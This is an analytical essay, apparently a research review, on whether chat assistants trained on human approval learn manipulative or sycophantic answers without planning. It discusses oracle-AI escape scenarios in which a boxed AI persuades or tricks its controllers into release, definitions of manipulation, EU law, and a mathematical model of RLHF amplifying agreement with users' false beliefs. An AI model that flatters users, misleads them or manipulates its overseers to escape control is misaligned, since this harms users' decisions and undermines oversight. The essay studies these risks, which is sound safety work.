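# Manipulative answers produced by training on approval, without strategy in the model

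## The claim that only very capable answering systems manipulate, and how assistants are trained

An AI system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. Writers on AI safety have worried about this for well over a decade, mostly about future systems that would be much cleverer than their users and could talk them into things. A second worry is about how developers train ordinary chat assistants. People compare or rate an assistant's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they like more common. Some of those answers may be flattering or misleading. If that is enough to produce manipulative answers, even a fairly stupid system can give them without planning anything.

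Both worries are about an *answerer*: an AI system that produces answers to questions and takes no other action.

### The oracle proposal

The older worry developed around a proposal to make powerful AI safe by limiting it to answering questions. Such an AI is called an *oracle*, a name that GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Part of the appeal is that people who agree on little else could agree on what a safe oracle would be. Libertarians and communists would build very different values into an AI that acts on its own, but either group would be content with one that stays confined and answers accurately.

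That example comes from *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the standard treatment of the subject, *Thinking inside the box* (2012) by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. They liked the proposal but did not trust the answers. According to GreaterWrong's summary, the 2012 paper cautiously concludes that an oracle is probably safer than an unconfined AI, and warns that an oracle could exploit its users' psychological weaknesses. The companion paper more bluntly calls social engineering (escaping by manipulating people) the oracle's most dangerous tool. It cites role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played the boxed AI and talked his way out in three of five attempts, although the gatekeepers stood to win $10 by refusing. Five games with such small stakes are weak evidence, and the argument relies more on a thought experiment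 about a committee of extremely persuasive people who think very fast and can guess each gatekeeper's weak points.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) put the same fear into a small formal model in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They say an oracle with enough knowledge and skill could plausibly trick or persuade its controllers into giving it more control, through bribery, feigned benevolence, or answers that quietly push events towards its release. They admit that nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people through answers, so they assume the worst case, reasoning that a design that is safe there should also be safe in easier cases. In their model, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle picks one output from a list. At least one output leads to its escape, and escape brings the highest possible reward, so a reward-maximising oracle picks an output that leads to escape.

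The first of the two designs, the counterfactual oracle, gets its reward only in rare rounds when the system hides the answer from everybody, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer automatically. In all other rounds the oracle shuts down with zero reward before anyone reads its answer, so a reader's reaction can never earn it anything. In a toy test, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, and publishing a prediction changed the outcome. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after the network publicly predicted 6. Training on the hidden rounds alone drove the error on those rounds to zero, but the error on published predictions stayed above zero. The design's limitation is that it learns to predict what happens when nobody sees the answer.

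The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of outputs that its designers believe to be safe, which in the extreme case is just "yes" and "no". Both designs guard against an oracle with a motive to escape, but a list with no messages that would help it escape could still include many flattering answers.

Writers disagree about whether an oracle needs goals. Yudkowsky argued informally that it does, because finding the few correct beliefs among the many incorrect ones is already a search with a goal. Luke Muehlhauser, working from a draft by Daniel Dewey, allowed for oracles without goals in his taxonomy, such as a predictor that only turns data into probabilities. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, accepted that his counterfactual design could work with a plain sequence predictor instead of a system with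 a utility function.

Removing a system's goals does not solve the problem, however. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, considers an oracle without agency that reports the probabilities of future events. People act on the report, which can change the probability, and several different reports might each turn out correct if announced, so something has to pick one. Heitzig argues that any rule the system uses to pick can be used to steer outcomes, and he proposes removing the choice. So even for a predictor, it is worth asking where the choice among possible answers is made.

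### The threshold argument

It is a short step from "a skilled enough oracle could trick us" to a comforting thought about systems that are not so skilled. Spelled out, the thought goes like this:

1. Answers do harm through manipulation only if something chooses them for their effect on the reader.
2. Choosing answers for their effect takes a good model of the reader.
3. Only a very capable system has a good model of its readers.
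4. So an answerer below some high level of capability poses no risk of manipulation.

None of the oracle papers sets out the argument this way, and most of it is reconstruction. Premise 3 is closest to the text, because Armstrong and O'Rourke tie the danger to knowledge and skill. But they say only that a sufficiently skilled oracle could trick people, which leaves open what an unskilled one could do. They build Premise 1 into their model without arguing for it, by having a reward-maximiser choose the bad output for its consequences. Premise 2 is a reconstruction from the description of an oracle that works out each gatekeeper's weaknesses.

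The conclusion is entirely a reconstruction, and the same paper comes close to denying it. Armstrong and O'Rourke say in passing that very weak manipulative oracles already exist, and give the example of news aggregation programs that feed people stories reinforcing what they already think. Nobody supposes that these programs plan to escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke return to superintelligence without developing the point, but it would be unfair to attribute the threshold argument to them. Readers could still naturally draw it from a literature whose examples are nearly all brilliant schemers, and if it were sound, people who build weaker assistants could stop worrying about manipulation.

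The argument depends on *strategic capability*, the ability to represent how an answer will affect its reader and to choose the answer because of that effect. A car salesman uses this ability when he notices that a customer is nervous about breakdowns, works out that a story about a stranded family will close the sale, and tells the story for that reason. Suppose that the dealership's manager, who never meets customers, keeps a list of sales lines and every month crosses out the ones that sold the fewest cars. After a year, a new recruit reads the surviving lines off a card, and one of them is about a stranded family. The customer hears the same story, even though neither the recruit nor the manager may know why it is on the card.

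### How developers make an assistant

Whether a chat assistant is more like the salesman or more like the card depends partly on where its answers come from.

The first stage is *pretraining*, in which a developer trains a large neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues text, which is different from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model that has only been pretrained. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar.

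The next stage is *fine-tuning on examples*. The developer continues the next-token training on questions paired with good answers, until the model replies to a question instead of continuing its text. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, needed about ten thousand examples, and Tülu 3, a later open model, used about a million. The mix of answers the model gives at this point is its *base policy*. Human taste has already influenced these answers, since somebody wrote or picked the examples, but nobody has yet judged the model's own answers.

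Training on approval starts with *human comparisons*, in which a *rater* sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Much of what people ask has no answer key. In one of Lambert's examples, someone is panicking about a presentation the next day. One possible reply is brisk (practise, sleep, stop overthinking it), while another opens with sympathy. It is much easier for a rater to say which is nicer to receive than which is correct. Some raters are models that stand in for people, and users also become raters when developers train on their feedback.

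Comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so the developer trains a second model to predict them. This *reward model* is usually a copy of the fine-tuned assistant, adapted to output a single number. Training raises the number for the answer the rater picked and lowers it for the other. The reward model can then score any answer without a person reading it. The comparisons carry information about truth only to the extent that raters tend to pick true answers over false ones.

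*Reinforcement learning* uses the score to train the assistant. The assistant writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over tens of thousands of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). A penalty limits how far the assistant moves from the starting model, because the score only approximates what the developer wants, and optimising hard for an approximation tends to give bad results. The comparisons, reward model and updates together are called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

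*Best-of-N sampling* uses the same score but doesn't change the model. The system generates N answers to one question, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the top-scoring one. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the top-scoring answers, a method called rejection sampling, which typically uses ten to thirty or more candidates per prompt.

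These last steps all involve *selection on approval*, which makes some answers likelier because raters or a reward model score them highly. Best-of-N is the clearest case. The same model writes every candidate answer, with the same understanding of its reader, so if the winners are more ingratiating than the average candidate, the selection caused the difference.

RLHF is a less clear-cut case, because it changes the model. Still, in the standard set-up the model gives one answer to one prompt and receives a single score for the whole answer, which has no influence on the next prompt. Standard RLHF therefore doesn't reward the long-term strategy that the oracle writers feared, although Lambert adds that developers can model conversations of several turns over a longer horizon. RLHF doesn't require an ability to plan, but a model may still pick up some from its pretraining text or from other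 kinds of training.

Training on human approval, through RLHF, is now only one part of how assistants are trained. A growing share of the computation goes into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on a check of the answer, as in a mathematics problem with a known solution. If the check is sound, a wrong answer gets no reward, however appealing it is. But preference training still shapes manner and tone, and it also covers questions that have no checkable answer, including most requests for personal advice. DeepSeek R1, known for learning from verifiable rewards, had a final training stage that combined them with reward models of general preferences. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether users like the responses among the considerations in choosing reward signals for ChatGPT's models, along with correctness and safety.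 It also reports that an April 2025 update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a separate reward signal.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that no person will read. RLHF, by contrast, rewards an answer for how a reader reacted to it or for how a model predicts a reader would react. An older paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, warns that training by human feedback also trains an oracle in "the skills and usefulness of social engineering", because the system will learn that certain responses make reward likelier. The paper also predicts that the system will build an extensive model of the humans who give the reward, but a system can learn which responses make reward likelier without such a model.

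The objection to the threshold argument starts from that gap. If raters sometimes prefer an answer because it flatters them or sounds surer than it should, selection on approval will tend to make such answers more common. Users will then get them because of their effect on earlier readers, which is enough to satisfy premise 1. But the selection happened in training, score by score, as it did with the manager's list, and the answerer needed no idea of how its words affect anyone, so premise 2 may be false. A defender could reply that the reward model is itself a model of the reader. In a limited sense it is, but it predicts only which answer a rater will pick, it need not be very capable to do that, and developers who train directly on people's ratings can do without it. The defender could also insist that premise 1 was always about choices made by the answerer itself. Premise 2 then survives,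 but premise 1 fails, because users get the harmful answers without the answerer having chosen them for their effect.

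## Whether an influence that nobody intends can be manipulation

A car salesman who tells a nervous customer a story about a stranded family is manipulating him, but it is less obvious whether a recruit who reads the same story off a card is too. If the recruit isn't, then an assistant without strategic capability never manipulates its users either, however its answers affect them. The answer depends partly on what "manipulation" means, and philosophers, biologists and lawyers have defined it in incompatible ways.

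### Definitions that require an aim

In ordinary speech, manipulation is something people do on purpose. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) cite a definition by Susser and co-authors in which a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them. Similarly, under the standard philosophical definition that Don Fallis explains in *Lying and Deception*, you lie if you say something you believe to be false with the intent to deceive, although several philosophers now doubt that the intent is necessary.

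Some writers set a weaker requirement. Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues also cite, requires only that the manipulator is trying to achieve something and is reckless about how. A recruit who wants the sale and doesn't care how they get it would count as a manipulator, but one who thinks the card contains useful advice would not.

Intent also has to be defined for an AI system. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They also describe a test, which Ashton adapted from criminal law, of whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. Both come close to requiring strategic capability, and both are hard to apply to a language model because nobody can directly check what it foresees.

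### Definitions that look at why a signal exists

Biologists need a notion of deception that works without intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978 that animal signals in general are better understood as manipulating the receiver than as informing it. In their account, a signal spreads by natural selection if it gets other animals to do things that benefit the signaller, whether or not the signaller understands anything.

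The philosopher Brian Skyrms made the idea exact in 2010, and Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, set out his version. The information that a signal $m$ carries about a state of the world $q$ is

$$I(m,q)=\log_2\frac{P(q\mid m)}{P(q)}$$

This quantity is zero if the signal leaves the probability of $q$ unchanged, and positive if the signal raises it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a bush has a 10% chance of containing a *Photinus* female, and that a flash of the right pattern raises the chance to 80%. The flash carries $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits in favour of a *Photinus* female. If the bush actually contains a *Photuris*, those three bits are misinformation because they raise the probability of something false. For Skyrms, a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation and systematically benefits senders at receivers' expense, compared with what would happen if the receiver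 knew the truth and acted in its own interest.

The condition that the sender must gain from deception is awkward to apply to a chat assistant. Once trained, an assistant gains nothing when a user believes it, unless we count the reward it received in training or the money its developer makes. Artiga and Paternotte reject the condition for a different reason. They argue that deception can't require the deceiver to gain and the victim to lose, because people tell white lies that help the listener, and some tell lies that slightly harm the liar and help someone else. They admit that they found no real cases of such generous deception in other species and had to invent examples.

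Their own definition relies on *function*, meaning the effect that explains why a thing exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. They call something deceptive if its function is to produce misinformation or withhold information, and it does mislead. This separates deception from error. A capuchin monkey that gives a mistaken alarm call misleads its group, but monkeys have alarm calls because the calls were right often enough. Other capuchins give false alarms to distract dominant animals from food, which is deception.

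Artiga and Paternotte allow two sources of function, natural selection and somebody's intention. Training on approval is neither, so applying their account to an assistant means extending it. The extension seems fair, since training also keeps some variants and discards others because of their effects. Someone could object that training is too short to create a function. Artiga and Paternotte answer a similar objection, that deceptive animal traits may never be stable for long, by saying that recent selection is enough to give a trait a function.

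It is harder to say which effect the training selected for. Suppose raters prefer a wrong answer because it is neatly laid out. Training then reinforces the error along with the layout, and misleading people is a by-product, just as the heart's thump is a by-product of pumping blood. If raters instead prefer the answer because it sounds sure and they believe it, misleading them is part of why such answers become common. Only the second case is deceptive under a functional definition.

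Deception is also not quite the same as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, because people can also manipulate with true statements. If I want to keep you off a plane, I can tell you about real crashes. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) began as a defense of the view that deception is a kind of manipulation but abandoned it, partly because of Artiga and Paternotte's arguments. So a functional account of manipulation needs its own wording. The natural candidate defines manipulation as influence that exists because it moves people by means other than accurate information or good reasons.

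### Definitions based on indifference

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes a speaker who is neither honest nor lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, as long as it serves his purpose, and he hides this indifference. A politician who praises the founding fathers to look patriotic, for example, may be bullshitting even if he says nothing false.

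Michael Klenk defends a related view in *Rethinking Manipulation*, on which manipulation depends on whether the aim of revealing reasons to people explains the choice of how to influence them. Someone who shares fake news to show which group he belongs to isn't choosing it to reveal reasons, so his influence can be manipulative even if he has no wish to mislead. Klenk used to call this indifference to revealing reasons "carelessness", but dropped the word because it made readers picture lazy people. A manipulator can choose his methods very carefully and still not care whether they give anyone a good reason.

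The view competes with the popular idea that manipulation is always hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what has to be hidden. If it is how the influence was produced, then all unlabelled AI-written text would be manipulative. He also imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of a meal he ordered. The user can see that the remark is meant to shame him, but it may still be manipulative.

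The test of indifference is harder to apply to a machine than to a person. A system with no aims doesn't aim to reveal reasons, so everything it writes would count as manipulative, including a correct train time. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, Klenk considers all influence that isn't accidental, rather than only intentional influence, and includes recommender systems and generative AI. One way to apply this approach is to ask whether the process that selected the answers was indifferent. Selection on approval is then indifferent wherever raters can't tell a true answer from a false one.

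### Incentive without intent

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation could include, without settling on a single definition. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. *Intent* is the reasoning or planning described above. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. *Harm* is the most contested of the four, because people disagree about which changes are bad and about what would have happened to the person otherwise. For example, switching organ donation from opt-in to opt-out greatly increases registrations because people tend to keep the default, and one could call that a beneficial manipulation or a harm to autonomy.

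An incentive may have no effect if the system has too little data or capacity to find the rewarded behaviour, or if its outputs barely influence anyone. Carroll and colleagues think that RLHF probably creates an incentive to win raters' approval by any available means. They mention the possibility that language models sound authoritative when they are wrong because the tone fools raters. This was a conjecture in 2023, and they described work on measuring incentives and intent in language models as preliminary.

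They want to include intent because it would identify systems that reliably act on their incentives, and they contrast chance behaviour with behaviour that is part of a "deliberate, systematic pattern". But a pattern can be systematic without being deliberate, as with the dealership's card, and approval training could make an assistant act on its incentives just as reliably. Such an assistant would have the incentive, and probably the covertness and harm, without the intent.

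### An orchid, a horse, a palm reader and a headline

Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like a female bee or wasp. A male tries to mate with the flower, gets nothing for it, and carries the pollen to the next one.

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed he had taught Hans to count, and rewarded right answers with food. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the taps, and Hans had learned to stop when they straightened a little at the right number.

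The palm reader is the psychologist Ray Hyman. In Hyman (1977), *Cold Reading*, he recounts that he started reading palms as a teenager to earn money and thought it was nonsense. His clients were so satisfied that after a few years he firmly believed in it. Then a friend, a professional mentalist, suggested that he tell people the opposite of what their lines indicated. Clients were just as satisfied with the reversed readings. Hyman describes a "vicious circle" in which satisfied clients make the reader more confident, and says that a system of divination doesn't survive unless clients find it persuasive.

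A news site might show half its readers one headline and half another, then keep the one that gets more clicks. The winner could be "Doctors beg you to stop eating this fruit", above a story about how grapefruit interacts with a few medicines.

| Case | Does anyone aim to mislead? | Does it exist because it misleads? | Is it chosen without regard to truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchid | No | Yes | The plant cares about nothing; natural selection favoured whatever got pollen moved |
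| Clever Hans | No | Probably not | Hans has no view of the sums; his owner rewarded correct answers |
| Sincere palm reader | No | Yes, if clients' false impressions keep it going | The reader cares about truth, but his clients' approval does not track it |
| Tested headline | The editor aims at clicks | Only if readers clicked because of a false promise | Yes |

Hans differs from the other examples because the crowd's belief that he could count was a by-product of his training. Von Osten rewarded him for right numbers and got them, and a circus trainer who knew the trick would have fed him for the same taps. Hans also resembles an agreeable assistant more than a persuasive one, because he gave questioners the answers they expected and didn't change their minds about the sums. He would presumably have tapped eleven times for a questioner who thought that seven and five make eleven.

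The palm reader is the example closest to chat assistants, and he poses a problem for two definitions. He doesn't intend to mislead, and he isn't indifferent either, since he honestly tries to tell people the truth about themselves, but his clients are still misled. Hyman describes talented readers who work from clothes, posture and reactions, but stresses that even an incompetent one can succeed with a stock speech. In a classroom demonstration in the 1940s, Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same character sketch, taken mostly from a newsstand astrology book, and told them it came from a personality test. They rated its accuracy at 4.26 out of 5 on average, and 16 of them gave it full marks.

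Hyman's own story is weaker evidence. He tried the reversed readings on only "a few clients", and he describes how approval built up his belief but not which phrases it led him to keep or drop. *Manual for Cold Reading Workshop* (Hyman, 2012) repeats the episode and adds that clients accepted statements that seemed quite concrete, such as one about a serious condition of the head or brain at around thirty.

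The headline case depends on why people clicked. If the winning version was clearer, there is no fault under a functional definition, but there may be one under an indifference definition, because the site would have kept a misleading version just as readily. Carroll and colleagues suspect something similar happened on social media, where recommender systems may have learned to promote sensational posts because these drew engagement. Companies later had to demote clickbait explicitly, though Carroll and colleagues say network effects or ordinary supply and demand probably explain at least part of its spread.

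### Four answers about a café

The definitions must also allow for answers that are bad, pushy or sugary but not manipulative. Suppose a woman asks a chat assistant whether to put her savings into a café.

In an *honest error*, the assistant confuses her city's rules with another's and tells her that outdoor tables need no licence. This could cost her money, but raters never rewarded the mistake for its effect on readers. In *open persuasion*, the assistant urges her to wait a year and shows that her budget assumes half the usual rent. She knows that the answer is meant to change her mind, and she can check the rent. An answer that calls the café's name delightful is *mere flattery* if she enjoys the compliment and it doesn't affect her decisions.

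A *manipulative* answer might tell her that people with her instincts rarely regret taking the leap. Nothing about the café supports this, but it makes her more confident. If such answers are common because raters liked feeling more confident, the functional definition applies even if nobody planned them.

The wording alone doesn't always show which kind of answer it is. If raters tend to prefer being told that they need no permit, the licence mistake is no longer innocent. If she asked for a frank opinion of the whole plan and got only the compliment, that would be sycophancy, which researchers have measured in deployed assistants. To tell these apart, one needs to know something about how the answers became common.

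### How European law treats intent

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI practices that meet four conditions. Someone must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must deploy subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

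In the AI Act's ban on manipulation, "purposefully" suggests that intent is required, while "or the effect" suggests that it isn't. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* mostly favour the second reading. They treat a provider's intent to distort behaviour as sufficient but not necessary, and they include systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". One example is a system that learned manipulative techniques because these can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. So in the Commission's view, the ban can cover manipulation that a system learned from people's approval.

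A system whose manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate measures to prevent significant harms that were reasonably likely. A system that incidentally makes things up may also fall outside it, particularly if the provider warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health. The Commission doesn't say precisely what makes behaviour incidental. A habit rewarded in thousands of comparisons during training is hard to describe as incidental, though a provider could argue that it is.

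The requirement of significant harm excludes far more cases, such as an assistant that overpraises a poem. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits vulnerable users and encourages extreme exercise without rest or water, which could lead to a heart attack. It adds that the prohibitions should be read narrowly because the penalties are so high, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

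The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the Court of Justice of the EU has the final word. Legal systems also differ on whether manipulation requires intent. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

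The ban doesn't settle what manipulation is, because a legislature can prohibit a dangerous effect without deciding that the product causing it is a manipulator. A ban on toys that children can choke on, for example, doesn't imply that the toys intend harm.

### Whether to keep intent in the definition

The best reason to count only intended influence as manipulation is that intent helps predict behavior. A salesman who wants the sale will try another story when the first one fails. He will adjust to a customer he has never met, and may hide what he is doing if the manager walks in. A card with a sales pitch printed on it can do none of this. Someone who hears that an assistant manipulates its users will look for a hidden plan, when the cause may be the ratings used to train it.

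Carroll and colleagues add that a definition of manipulation without intent may include too much. For example, a system that tries random actions during training might once take a covert and harmful action that its reward happens to favour. Incentive, covertness and harm are all present, but it looks like an accident.

The accident is the easier of the two to deal with. A functional definition excludes a single random action because it has no history of selection, the same reason it excludes the capuchin's mistaken alarm. The point about expectations is a good reason to say separately whether a system has a strategy, which researchers can try to test. It doesn't show that harm without a strategy needs a milder name, because the woman who signs a lease after an assistant flatters her into it is bound by the lease either way. People can also still be responsible when the definition doesn't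 require intent. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do, and the dealership's manager is responsible for his card.

A usable definition of a manipulative answer is therefore functional. An answer is manipulative if it influences readers' beliefs or choices by something other than accurate information and good reasons, and if answers like it are common because that kind of influence won approval. Agreement that only repeats what a user already thinks is a borderline case, since it doesn't change the user's opinion but may harden it.

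Someone who prefers the intent-based definition can still accept that selection on approval makes pleasing answers more common, that assistants flatter their users, or that raters sometimes reward wrong answers. Those claims are about frequencies and don't depend on what the answers are called. The definition does affect what evidence is needed to call an answer manipulative. The intent-based definition requires finding a strategy inside the model, but it can be just as difficult to show what the functional one requires, which is that raters preferred the answer for its misleading or flattering effect and not for its length or layout.

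The choice of definition also affects the threshold argument. If manipulation requires intent, the argument's conclusion could be true of a weak assistant without being reassuring, because the assistant's answers could do the same damage without counting as manipulation. Under the functional definition, the conclusion is false if training on approval has selected for answers that mislead or steer people.

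## How choosing answers by approval favours those that please

The objection that selection on approval favours flattering or misleading answers has three premises:

1. The base policy produces some answers that are pleasing but worse than the alternatives.
2. Raters make systematic mistakes in favour of those answers.
3. Training makes highly rated answers likelier.

If all three are true, training should make the pleasing but worse answers likelier, whether or not the model plans anything.

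Premise 1 is hard to dispute, because pretraining text is full of people politely agreeing with each other, and premise 3 describes what RLHF and best-of-N sampling do. Most of the doubt is about premise 2. The mistakes have to be systematic, because random ones tend to cancel out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on comparisons in which random noise had changed about a third of the labels, and extra comparisons still improved the answers much as they did without the noise. If many raters prefer agreement, that bias doesn't cancel out, and Sharma and co-authors found signs of such a bias in human preference data.

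"In favour" is still vague, because raters might choose the pleasing answer often but by a small margin, and reject it rarely but strongly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out what kind of bias matters and how much it changes the answers.

### How the reward changes the mix of answers

Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which the user has a false belief. Suppose the woman with the café plan thinks outdoor tables need no licence, but her city requires one. Each possible answer either agrees with her or corrects her, and the more likely a policy is to agree, the more sycophantic it is.

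In their model of RLHF, the developer looks for the policy that maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The distance between the two policies is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, averaged over the answers that the new policy gives. It is zero if nothing has changed.

The best policy under this trade-off has an exact formula. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$,

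$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, training multiplies the odds that the model gives the first rather than the second by about 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and by about 148 at $\beta=5$.

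Now let $g$ measure some trait of an answer, for example 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects her. The new policy's average of $g$ equals the base policy's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Since $Z$ is itself the base policy's average of $e^{\beta r}$, subtracting the old average of $g$ leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

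A covariance is positive if two quantities tend to be high together. So training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the answers the base policy already gives, those with the trait tend to have a higher $e^{\beta r}$. The trait could be length, warmth or accuracy. If raters reliably reward accuracy, the same training makes answers more accurate.

With only two groups, the equation becomes simpler. Let $p_1$ be the share of agreeing answers in the base policy and $p_0$ the share of correcting ones, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ in each group. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

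$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Agreement becomes more common if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, and less common if it is smaller. The product $p_1p_0$ is close to zero if the model almost always corrects the user. For example, if a model reliably gives the right licensing rules, whatever the user believes, raters see few answers that agree with a mistaken user and so have few to select.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

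Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. If raters pick the first answer with probability $P$, the difference in scores is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. For a 60% preference, the difference is $\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

Only *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore define raters' bias as the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer, averaged over mixed pairs. They prove that this bias equals the gap between the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity.

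The bias is towards whatever the user believes. Raters might favour answers that agree with the user whether the user overestimates or underestimates crime, so collecting equal amounts of data from both kinds of user doesn't remove the bias.

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when weak optimisation for their approval would make it less common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of agreeing answers each beat a correction in 60% of comparisons, but the other 5% are so grovelling that they win only once in 10,000. Raters would still prefer agreement in 57% of pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction. But an agreeing answer's average log-odds of winning would be slightly negative, at about −0.08. Weak optimisation would therefore make agreement less common, and a developer who only counted votes could predict the opposite.

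Raters' choices may also not fit the Bradley–Terry model, for instance if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the raters' bias favours agreement by 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They show that the two are guaranteed to have the same sign only when the bias is large compared with the reward model's error on mixed pairs.

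They suggest two reasons why raters might have the bias. Raters may like answers that sound supportive even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and think the agreeing answer is right. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, as when users click thumbs-up on replies to their own messages. They didn't test this conjecture.

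### A worked example

Suppose that 20% of the base policy's answers agree with the woman about the licence and 80% correct her, and that an answer's reward depends only on which of these it does. When raters compare one answer of each kind, they prefer the agreeing one 60% of the time. The reward for agreeing is therefore higher by $\ln 1.5$, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^\beta$.

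At $\beta=5$ the multiplier is about 7.6, which raises the odds of agreement from 0.25 (a probability of 20%) to about 1.9 (about 65%). Raters' mild preference has turned an occasional mistake into the usual answer. If raters instead prefer correction in 60% of mixed pairs, the same training reduces agreement to about 3%.

| Optimisation pressure $\beta$ | Agreement if 60% of raters' choices favour it | Agreement if 60% favour correction |
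|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Best-of-N sampling has its own version of the covariance result. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. An answer wins if the other $N-1$ candidates all score no higher, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in any trait is

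$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\,U^{N-1}\right)$$

In the café example, the woman gets a correction from best-of-16 only if all sixteen candidates are corrections. The probability of that is $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%, so she gets an agreeing answer about 97% of the time.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a 51% preference for agreement would have the same effect as a 99% preference if the reward model learned the preference correctly. With a 51% preference, reweighting at $\beta=5$ would raise agreement only from 20% to 23%.

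The 97% depends heavily on the assumption that answers differ in nothing else raters care about. Suppose the average gap between the groups is still $\ln 1.5$, but scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, because some answers are also clearer or more useful. Best-of-16 then picks an agreeing answer only about a third of the time, which is still more than 20%.

Rare, high-scoring answers can also reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 10 because they are brilliantly explained. Agreeing answers score higher on average, so weak optimisation ($\beta=0.1$) makes agreement more common. At $\beta=1$, the few brilliant corrections gain so much probability that agreement becomes rarer than in the base policy.

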